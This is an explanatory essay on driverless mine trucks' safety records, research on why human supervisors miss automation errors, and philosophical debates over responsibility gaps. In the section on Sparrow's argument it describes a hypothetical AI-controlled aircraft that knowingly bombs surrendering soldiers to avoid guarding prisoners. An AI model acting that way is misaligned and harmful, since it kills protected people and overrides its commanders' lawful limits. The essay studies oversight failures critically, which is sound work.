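The injury rate was almost 40 times lower with driverless trucks. Rough roads and rock dropped in by excavators jolted the drivers of crewed trucks, and many of the injuries were to backs, necks and shoulders. Only three people were injured in the driverless operation. One hurt a shoulder lifting a refuelling hose, another was testing a truck when its retarder, a kind of brake, engaged suddenly, and the third put a hand into a spinning lidar unit that looked still.

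Contact with other machines was 72% less frequent, close to BHP's figure of 75% for collisions. The same incidents can therefore support a claim of a 10% improvement or one of more than 70%, depending on whether the count includes lane departures and warnings. Most of the contacts involving crewed trucks were probably knocks from excavators during loading, so they are weak evidence of the danger to someone in a pickup.

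Clean-up machines, such as the bulldozers that clear spilled rock around an excavator, are the exception. The software can switch a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, so a bulldozer operator who isn't watching the screen may suddenly be working in a truck's path. Crewed trucks hardly ever caused such incidents, which supports the idea that automation moves some of the risk to people outside the machine. But when a truck detects a bulldozer and stops, the incident is much less serious than a collision, and the system may simply record more of these stops.

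The fall from 589 to 51 is less convincing. The annual rates at Jimblebar were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, yet Pascoe and colleagues give an overall rate of 921, higher than any of the five. An average over several years must lie between the lowest year and the highest, so the annual and overall figures can't rest on the same incidents and hours. The researchers don't explain the difference. The rate also fell by about 90% in the last year, and a change in how the mine counted hours or incidents could explain that drop at least as well as safer trucks.

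Pascoe and colleagues also found that staff had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents as having "financial" rather than "safety" impacts. They missed these incidents until they widened their search. Counting only the safety incidents would have made the driverless trucks look better than they were.

That matters for BHP's 75% figure, because it is based on the same mine. A collision between two trucks with nobody in them could easily be recorded as a financial loss. AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* reports that a BHP executive gave the figure while explaining the company's plans to automate more trucks. BHP was also comparing different mines, whose roads, traffic and weather may differ. The company separately reported a 65% fall in events that could have killed someone across its Western Australian iron ore mines between the 2018 and 2022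 financial years, but it credited automation with only part of this.

Rio Tinto's comparison shows the largest difference, with about a tenth as many near misses at autonomous sites. Most of those sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that they may differ from the company's other mines in more than automation. Rio Tinto's "near misses" must also be a much narrower category than the warnings in Jimblebar's database, because Jimblebar's system detected 135 possible collisions, or 271 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate of 0.27.

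Haight and Burgess-Limerick nonetheless conclude that the overall collision risk appears to be lower by a factor of ten. In a later summary, *Lessons for the safe implementation of automation in mining*, they call the safety and health benefits "undeniable". This is true for the people who used to drive the trucks. The company figures and the rate of contacts at Jimblebar also suggest that driverless trucks collide less often. But the factor of ten matches only Rio Tinto's figures and the doubtful annual rates, and none of these comparisons separates out the risk to people in other vehicles or on foot.

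A better comparison would count the same serious events for both types of truck, such as any contact with an occupied vehicle, at mines with similar roads and traffic. It would also have to count the hours people spent near the trucks. If a mine keeps people away from driverless trucks, its accident rate may fall even if each encounter is no safer. That is still a real improvement, but a mine where people and driverless trucks mix more freely might not get it.

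### Escondida and Centinela

Two Chilean copper mines have had more recent accidents. In 2025 the main union at BHP's Escondida mine said that a driverless truck had hit a mechanical shovel on 25 August and that another had overturned the week before. The union reported no injuries. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March and that the shovel collision had not put anyone in danger, according to *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues.

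BHP said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while machines moved material in the open pit. The union's president, Patricio Tapia, pointed out that workers still maintained the roads and did other jobs in the area. The union has often criticized BHP and has gone on strike during pay negotiations, so neither is a neutral source. Tapia's point is consistent with the Australian records, in which most of the people at risk were doing supporting jobs such as watering roads.

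At about 7:15 on 12 November 2026, a driverless Caterpillar truck left the road at Antofagasta Minerals' Centinela mine and fell down a slope. Chile's mining regulator, Sernageomin, confirmed the accident, and nobody was hurt. The truck had reportedly lost communication with the control system first, but investigators had not established whether this caused the fall, according to Diario El Zonda.

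Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* suggests that the driverless truck in Chile went off course because its remote operator could no longer steer or brake it. That can't be the whole explanation if the truck worked like those in Australia, which drive themselves and stop when they lose contact. It may have failed to stop, or it may have braked and slid, as trucks at Jimblebar sometimes did. The loss of contact could also have been a coincidence or an early sign of another fault.

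### Has a driverless truck killed anyone?

Searches in English, Spanish and Chinese turned up no death caused by a haul truck in autonomous mode. OpenAutonomy (2025), a trade website that promotes the technology, repeats a claim by the manufacturer Caterpillar that its driverless trucks had covered 90 million miles without a lost-time injury, meaning one that keeps someone off work. The claim leaves out minor injuries and near misses.

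News reports of two mine deaths in 2026 don't establish that driverless trucks were involved, so they aren't evidence that the trucks are unsafe. A worker died while doing maintenance at Escondida on 23 September. The union said the work was on a shovel, according to El Dínamo's *Accidente fatal en Minera Escondida* (2026), but Cambero and Madry's *World's largest copper mine halts operations after worker death* cites the union as saying that the accident involved a front-end loader. Neither account mentions a driverless truck. A haul truck accident also killed an employee at the Morenci mine in Arizona that year, but KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine* doesn't say whether the truck had a driver.

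Maintenance can be dangerous even when the automation isn't in control. At Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine in Western Australia, an electrician was working on a stationary autonomous truck when it moved and crushed a light vehicle parked beside it. Nobody was hurt. According to AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle*, neither autonomous nor remote operation is thought to have caused the movement.

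Drivers of crewed haul trucks do die in accidents. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* describes the death of a driver who lost control of a loaded truck on a long ramp in August 2018. Report No. 277 in the same series describes a fatal accident the following June, when a truck rode over a windrow and fell 15 metres down a pit wall. The truck at Centinela had a broadly similar fall, but nobody was on board.

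The lack of known deaths is weaker evidence of safety for everyone else at the mine. Fatal accidents were fairly rare with crewed trucks too, and one truck hitting an occupied pickup could kill several people. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Australia, while most driverless trucks are now in China. China's state broadcaster puts the number operating there at nearly 6,000, well above GlobalData's count. 吴 (2026) acknowledges in *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地*, an article from China's Economic Daily, that the trucks have trouble recognising and responding to hazards in extreme weather and on damaged roads, but gives no accident figures. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether China's fleet, the world's largest, matches the Australian safety record.

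## Why do human supervisors miss the machine's errors?

Watching a machine that nearly always works is difficult, and supervisors get less practice at taking over as the machine improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where computers handled routine control and operators stood by in case something went wrong.

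Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, so operators get whatever is left, including the rare and difficult cases. These need more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong. But people keep a skill by using it, and the computer now does the work operators used to practise on. Operators also lose their feel for what the plant is doing, which people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer must act on very little information. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in training.

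Organisations install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and human judgement may not be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to make the decision.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures. Safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, yet few of their solutions would work unless people adapted them.

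### Vigilance and complacency

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events. Bainbridge, citing research that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can stay vigilant for only about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

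Complacent supervisors may be wide awake, but they check the machine too little because it seems to be working well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how this affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

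People caught the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. This suggests that when they had other tasks, they missed failures because they took attention away from the task that seemed to need it least, not simply because they tired of watching. A supervisor with nothing else to do might therefore perform well, but half-hour sessions can't show how a mine controller performs after six hours without a break.

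Experienced air traffic controllers can also miss the machine's errors. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports a simulator experiment in which controllers used software that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The software improved their performance and reduced their mental workload when it was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked manually. AviationPros' *Texas Tech psychology student finds less automation better for air traffic controllers* describes a similar experiment, in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple simulator with four levels of automation. After the system failed, those who had worked with more automation were less able to detect collisions.

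### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people notice when an automated aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, while the others relied on their instruments. The researchers told the first group that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

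| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

All but one student followed at least one wrong instruction. The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain why they followed it. They still did better overall than the students without the aid, because it was usually right. But this average counts every event equally, and one wrong missile launch can outweigh many correct ones.

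Students meeting a course requirement also had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it used experts on tasks suited to their work. Five of the nine with it used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in and no knowledge of.

Experts still make these errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but it also led them to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

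Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a task closer to air defence. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages appear to include trials where the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

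The public got only 52% of the practice identifications right, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. But the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overtrust. That figure looks too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Each of the 236 cadets saw five of the easier aircraft and received AI advice on about four in nine of them. That makes roughly 524 trials with advice, and the analysis covers 516 of them.

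The cadets followed wrong advice far less often than Skitka's students did, possibly because the cadets had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

### Modes, lost skills and too many machines

An attentive supervisor can still misunderstand what the machine is about to do, because the same order or display can mean different things in different modes. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, an order to make the launchers ready caused a launch because the Patriot battery was still in automatic mode. In 2019, mine workers about to board two stopped trucks mistook a temporary halt for a complete one. Bainbridge described a related problem, in which an automatic controller hides a growing fault by compensating for it, until nobody can control the fault. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

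Bainbridge's evidence for skill loss is less direct. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot in both directions. Bainbridge inferred that experienced operators who only monitor will come to perform like beginners. That is plausible, but comparing experts with beginners doesn't measure how fast an expert's skill declines. Bainbridge also worried that later generations of supervisors would lack the skills that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned through manual control and still relied on. A mine that opens with driverless trucks may likewise employ controllers who have never driven a mine truck.

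The number of machines matters too. Suppose that each driverless truck needs a controller's attention once every 30 minutes, for one minute on average. With 25 trucks, about the average for mine controllers, the controller is busy for 25/30, or 83%, of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula for queues gives the average time a truck waits for attention:

average wait = time per request × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

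The wait is two minutes with 20 trucks, five with 25 and 14 with 28, so going from 25 trucks to 28 almost triples it. A network failure is worse because it can stop every truck at once. If each truck then takes a minute, the last of 25 would wait 24 minutes. A controller with a long queue also has a strong reason to spend less time checking each truck.

### What can a person do with a veto?

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor may not know which of the machine's warnings to believe. Suppose that one radar track in 1,000 is hostile, and that software correctly labels 99% of hostile tracks and 99% of friendly ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the software labels 99 of them correctly. The other 99,900 are friendly, but it labels 1% of them, or 999, as hostile. The share of "hostile" labels that are correct is

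99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The software is right 99% of the time, but about 10 of every 11 of its "hostile" labels are wrong because friendly aircraft far outnumber hostile targets, as they did in Iraq in 2003.

Now suppose the system prepares to fire at every track labelled "hostile", and an operator can make one quick check, such as comparing the track with a list of expected flights. The check is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the software's.

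| What happens after a "hostile" label | Friendly tracks fired at | Hostile tracks not fired at |
|---|---|---|
| Operator allows every launch | 999 | 1 |
| Operator vetoes every launch | 0 | 100 |
| Operator checks every label | 100 | 11 |
| Operator has time to check half, and the machine fires unless vetoed | 549 | 6 |
| Operator has time to check half, and the machine waits for approval | 50 | 55 |

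In these figures, an operator with enough time to veto prevents nine out of ten mistaken launches, but when the window is too short, the result depends mostly on what the machine does if the operator doesn't respond. Patriot crews had ten seconds to veto a launch in 2003, and a manual decision in ship defence typically takes 15. Real air defences apply more tests before firing, so the figures aren't estimates of how often they would hit friendly aircraft.

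The check must also use different evidence from the software's. An operator who rereads the radar data that caused the software's error will tend to make the same error. The crew of *Gettysburg* didn't know its IFF had failed, so it had one fewer check than it thought.

### Do the remedies work?

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined whether frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones, known as the "cry wolf" effect. In radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five air traffic control facilities, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert.

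This weakens the case that reducing false alarms would be enough on its own, though some systems are much worse. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 alerts from a West African system over 11 months to be false, so even a controller who responded promptly to every alert would learn almost nothing from it.

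Another approach is to show people how far they should trust the machine. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, but in only 4.6% when told its testing was unfinished. The public barely distinguished between the two. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people in a simulated ship collision avoidance task followed an imperfect aid's advice more and performed better when told which information it used. However, an explanation that increases compliance would do harm when the advice is wrong.

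Warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in experiments with medical tasks that warnings reduced the influence of an AI's biases on people's decisions. But Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and followed it anyway. Effort may partly explain this. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Making checks quicker may therefore help more than reminding people to do them.

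To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where manual control would be absurd. The suggestion follows from the diagnosis, but Bainbridge did not report testing it. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators have to practise general strategies for solving problems.

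Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Adding a second crew member reduced neither, so organisations may be wrong to treat a second person as an independent safeguard.

Holding people accountable has worked better with students than with professionals. Cummings describes an experiment in which students who had to justify their performance in simulated flights made fewer errors of both kinds. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed similar demands on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable, however, checked more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming evidence that never appeared, so a supervisor's honest account of having checked may be wrong.

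Adaptive allocation passes tasks back and forth between person and machine to keep the person practised and informed. In simulated air traffic control, people did better during manual periods that came after a machine had gathered or analysed information for them. But at each handover people can mistake who is in control, and a missile crew with only seconds to act has no time for a handover.

Management by consent prevents the machine from acting when the supervisor says nothing, which is why it gives so few mistaken launches in the table. But it doesn't ensure that the supervisor checks the machine's advice before approving it. The students in Skitka's experiment worked under a form of consent, since the aid only gave instructions and they pressed the buttons. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Asking supervisors for their own answer first might make their approval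 more independent, but it would take more time and effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Could a less reliable machine be safer?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019) that people tend to become complacent about a machine because it is reliable. Supervisors stay alert when a machine makes frequent, visible mistakes, but when it almost never does, they relax and miss the mistakes that remain. A partly reliable machine with an alert supervisor can therefore be safer than a nearly perfect one with an inattentive supervisor.

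The rate of errors that get through is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors its supervisor misses. Suppose one machine is wrong 10% of the time and its supervisor misses 5% of the errors, for a combined error rate of 0.5%. If a better machine is wrong 1% of the time but its supervisor misses 80% of the errors, the combined rate rises to 0.8%. A machine that is wrong only 0.4% of the time has a lower rate than either, even without a supervisor. The argument therefore applies to machines that are reliable enough to make people relax but not reliable enough to run unsupervised. For this reason, Zerilli and colleagues recommend that, with some exceptions, high-stakes decisions should go only to machines that are significantly better than people.

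Some evidence links reliability to complacency. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a partly automated driving system failed at the end of a series of drives. When it failed, 86% of the drivers intervened only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were speeding, and two hit an obstacle.

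Other findings are evidence against making machines less reliable to keep people alert. In the 1993 flight simulator experiment, some of the systems with constant reliability had low reliability, so the variation, rather than the number of errors, seems to have kept people alert. A failure also may not keep people alert for long. In the driving experiment in *How Can I Trust You?*, trust fell after the automation failed but was rising again ten seconds after a second failure.

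Researchers also understand less about how trust develops than they once thought. Muir and Moray found that operators' trust rested first on faith in the machine and only later on its record (*Trust in automation. Part II*, 1996). Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with students running a simulated pasteurising plant and found that faith was not the best predictor of trust (*Revisiting human-machine trust*, 2021).

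People can also rely too little on a good machine. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants fell furthest short of the best possible use of a diagnostic aid when it was most reliable, because they gave its advice too little weight. But *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may be worse than none.

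A supervisor who must catch 95% of a poor machine's errors also has to check nearly everything, which uses up much of the time and labour that automation was meant to save. Adding errors to a good machine just to keep people alert is unsafe. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the machine, and in a missile battery some of the added errors could mislabel friendly aircraft.

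## Can harm by a machine leave nobody responsible?

Accidents in air traffic control, air defence and mining mostly don't support the view of some philosophers that harm by a machine can leave nobody to blame. Investigators usually find several people who did something wrong, and the harder questions are how much blame each deserves and who owes the victims an explanation. The philosophers have in mind cases where everyone involved may have an excuse. For example, a supervisor who has ten seconds to veto a launch, and no particular reason to doubt the computer, has a reasonable excuse if the missile hits a friendly jet. The engineers who wrote the computer's rules years earlier may have one too, since they knew nothing about that jet.

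### The argument from learning machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its classic form. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the manual passes control to the operator. The operator therefore answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't.
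3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine either, because it has better information than they do or works too fast.
5. Some of the harm these machines cause will therefore have nobody who can fairly be held responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so the manufacturer can't remove the errors without stopping the learning.

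Harm that is nobody's fault is not new. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the loss, for example through taxes or insurance. The worry is that learning machines will make such cases common, and Matthias doubts that people will stop using the machines.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

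In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI knows the soldiers are surrendering and bombs them for a reason, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. A person who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial.

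The programmer is responsible if the bombing resulted from negligence. But the programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever used it accepted that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that the programmer neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

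Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. That works for artillery, because an officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells may land off target. Sparrow replies that a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the more it decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its decisions.

The remaining candidate is the machine, which people could hold responsible only if they could punish it. Sparrow argues that punishment requires the machine to suffer in a way that people would take as seriously as human suffering, and doubts that machines will ever be able to. If they could, sending them to war would be no better than sending soldiers.

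Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that an army owes this respect even to its enemies.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument concerns the officer. An officer who knows that a weapon is unpredictable, and sends it where soldiers may surrender, has chosen to risk those soldiers' lives. The officer did not choose the bombing but can still be blamed for recklessness. To avoid this objection, Sparrow needs a case in which the officer had good reason to trust the weapon, but then the bombing starts to look like a terrible accident.

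The argument doesn't cover most of today's air defences. Sparrow accepts that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, but points out that a pilot who makes the final decision to fire may depend on software to tell friend from foe. The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries depended in much the same way on labels from computers that didn't learn.

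### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems. Their examples come from driving, medicine and government, but each gap has a counterpart in air traffic control, guided missiles and mine trucks.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | In 2019 two stopped mine trucks drove off as operators were about to board. If one had killed somebody, each person involved could have said they didn't know the trucks would restart. |
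| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions to the people affected | A pilot who obeys TCAS can't say why it chose a descent. Engineers had lost the reasons for some of its rules, so they might not know either. |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | If the FAA delays flights on SMART's advice, it may need the private company that built SMART to explain why. |
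| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to carry it out | Before the 2003 shootdowns, nobody acted on tests showing that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles. |

These gaps don't always occur together. When people neglect a duty to prevent harm, as in the Patriot example, there is usually someone to blame afterwards. Conversely, a mine operator may have taken every reasonable precaution, so that nobody is culpable for an accident, and still owe an injured worker an explanation.

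### Unpredictable machines or many hands?

Matthias's argument depends on a sharp contrast between learning machines and conventional programs. Matthias writes that errors in conventional programs are always the programmer's, and that people can always find and fix them. That claim is too simple, because Britain's flight planning system followed fixed rules and still nobody foresaw its failure in 2023.

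A program with fixed rules is predictable only to someone who can work through every case. A program with 50 yes-or-no inputs has 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, possible input combinations. Testing a million of them every second would take about 36 years. Engineers have better methods than trying every combination, but a program that follows its rules exactly can still do things that the people who wrote them didn't expect.

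But developers can stop a system from learning any further before they release it, and measure how often it makes mistakes. Matthias says that such statistics don't rule out errors and so don't help settle who is responsible. However, people are often responsible for risks without knowing when the harm will happen. If a mine manager knows that trucks slide on one wet trip in 10,000 and still sends a road crew onto the ramp in the rain, not knowing which trip will go wrong is a poor excuse.

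So unpredictability doesn't require machine learning, and it doesn't always excuse people. What political theorists call the problem of many hands better explains the trouble with assigning responsibility in these sectors. So many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies created responsibility gaps long before learning machines did. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, finds the same problem in many computer systems that use no AI.

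The controller, the Tupolev's crew, the managers at Zurich and the people who wrote the rules on TCAS all contributed to the Überlingen collision. One person's blame does not shrink because others are also to blame. Two burglars who carry off a safe together are each guilty of the theft. Likewise, the managers were no less at fault because the rules on TCAS were also bad.

When many people contribute to a harm, nobody is to blame only if each of them acted reasonably given what they knew. The case of the restarted trucks comes fairly close to that. But someone had decided that trucks could move off without checking whether anyone was about to board, and whether that person deserves blame depends on whether they should have foreseen the danger. Someone may well be to blame, but investigators may never find out who, because design decisions are old, records are incomplete and companies have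 reasons to keep quiet.

### The case against the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If responsibility for the harm can be traced to people, there is no gap. If it can't, and we can't sensibly blame the machine, then nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one.

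If a mine has taken every reasonable precaution and a driverless truck still hits a pickup, the sceptic says, the collision is a misfortune that needs no culprit, like the lightning strike on a haul truck in the records from Western Australia. If the mine skipped a precaution, whoever skipped it is to blame. Insisting on a culprit in every case also encourages people to blame whoever was closest, the operator in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

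Peter Königs asks whether responsibility gaps would matter even if they existed. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes this position as trusting existing institutions to handle whatever uncertainty is left. An injured driver needs money and medical care, which insurance can provide without anyone being found to blame. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp worry instead about what they call control gaps, where a machine is under less control than its risks require. On this view, looking for someone to blame distracts from the important question of whether a driverless truck is safe enough to run near people.

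Together these arguments are strong against the culpability gap but weaker against the other gaps. Even when nobody deserves punishment, a family can reasonably ask why a missile hit their relative's aircraft, and an insurance payment is not an explanation. A control gap also raises the separate question of who is responsible for closing it, since someone must have that duty.

Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that the two sides often talk past each other because they don't state their assumptions about what responsibility is. One dispute, which predates computers, is whether we blame and praise people because they are already responsible, or whether being responsible depends on our practices of blame and praise. Tigard's dilemma is most persuasive if responsibility exists independently of those practices. If it depends on them, a society might have good reasons to change them so that someone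 does answer for machines.

### Accepting the gap, or stepping into it

Danaher thinks responsibility gaps are sometimes worth accepting. The argument starts from tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves something wrong. People can persuade themselves there was no real conflict, hand the choice to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Handing it to a machine may be less of a burden than handing it to a person, presumably because a machine feels no guilt, but we get that benefit only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

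A naval officer who chooses between the "Normal" and "Sensitive" settings has to weigh the crew's safety against that of a passing airliner. Automatic fire spares the crew from making that choice in a few seconds. The officer who picks the setting and the designers who set the acceptable rate of mistaken launches still make it, and they can think about it calmly in advance. That is an advantage, but it doesn't create a gap in responsibility. A gap would exist only if nobody had made the choice, and then nobody would have considered the airliner's passengers.

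Goetze takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that computing professionals must take responsibility for what their systems do, even when they aren't blameworthy, because of the special connection between their work and the system's behaviour. Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement, and argues that legal liability, enforceable professional standards, new theories of responsibility and blaming the machine all avoid the problem without solving it.

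After the British failure, for example, the programmers' mistake may have been too ordinary to deserve much blame, but they would still owe the stranded passengers an explanation and help in putting things right. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose something similar for armies, a "blank check" in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility for a robot's actions. Unlike Goetze's designers, who have a duty to take responsibility, this person volunteers.

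Either proposal would help explain and repair the harm, but neither would make anyone guilty who wasn't already. A general who accepts responsibility for everything could also shield an official who ignored a test result, so taking responsibility works best alongside an investigation that establishes who did what.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is an attempt to prevent responsibility gaps at the design stage. The phrase comes from debates about weapons policy, where governments used it without agreeing what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical basis by adapting a theory of free will. On that theory, people control their actions when those actions come from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons.

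They set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its designers have made it possible to trace what it does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Formally making someone responsible for a machine is not enough if they don't control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can be "in the loop" and still lack control, because they press a button by reflex when a light comes on or don't understand what the system can do.

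The Patriot battery that shot down an F/A-18 in 2003 failed the tracking condition in two ways. It fired on an order meant only to ready the launchers, and it fired at a missile that didn't exist. Whether it met the tracing condition is less clear. The officer who gave the order helped cause the pilot's death, but it is doubtful that responsibility traces to that officer. The commanders who left the battery in automatic mode with its launchers on standby are better candidates, provided they understood that readying the launchers in that mode could make the battery fire.

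At a mine junction, the relevant reasons are to avoid hitting anyone and to follow the site's priority rules. A driverless truck tracks them well when its map is right, the road is dry and the pickup is broadcasting its position. It tracks them badly when the map shows a junction that drivers can't see, as at Jimblebar in 2014, or when the road is wet and nobody has lowered the speed limit. A mine can satisfy the tracing condition by making one planner responsible for each change to the map, if the planner knows how the trucks will use it and can stop traffic when something is wrong.

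Nobody approves the truck's individual moves, yet it may be under more meaningful control than a missile that an operator approves in a few seconds. The theory therefore doesn't imply that management by consent is always better than management by exception, which seems right given how often people approve bad advice. Its weakness is that tracking comes in degrees. Every system misses some relevant facts, and the two conditions don't specify how many it can miss before control stops being meaningful.

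### Gaps in mathematical models

Researchers have recently tried to define responsibility gaps precisely enough to prove results about them. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov count a person as responsible for a bad outcome if they could have acted in a way that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. There is a gap if the outcome occurs and nobody could have done this, and responsibility is diffused if more than one person could have.

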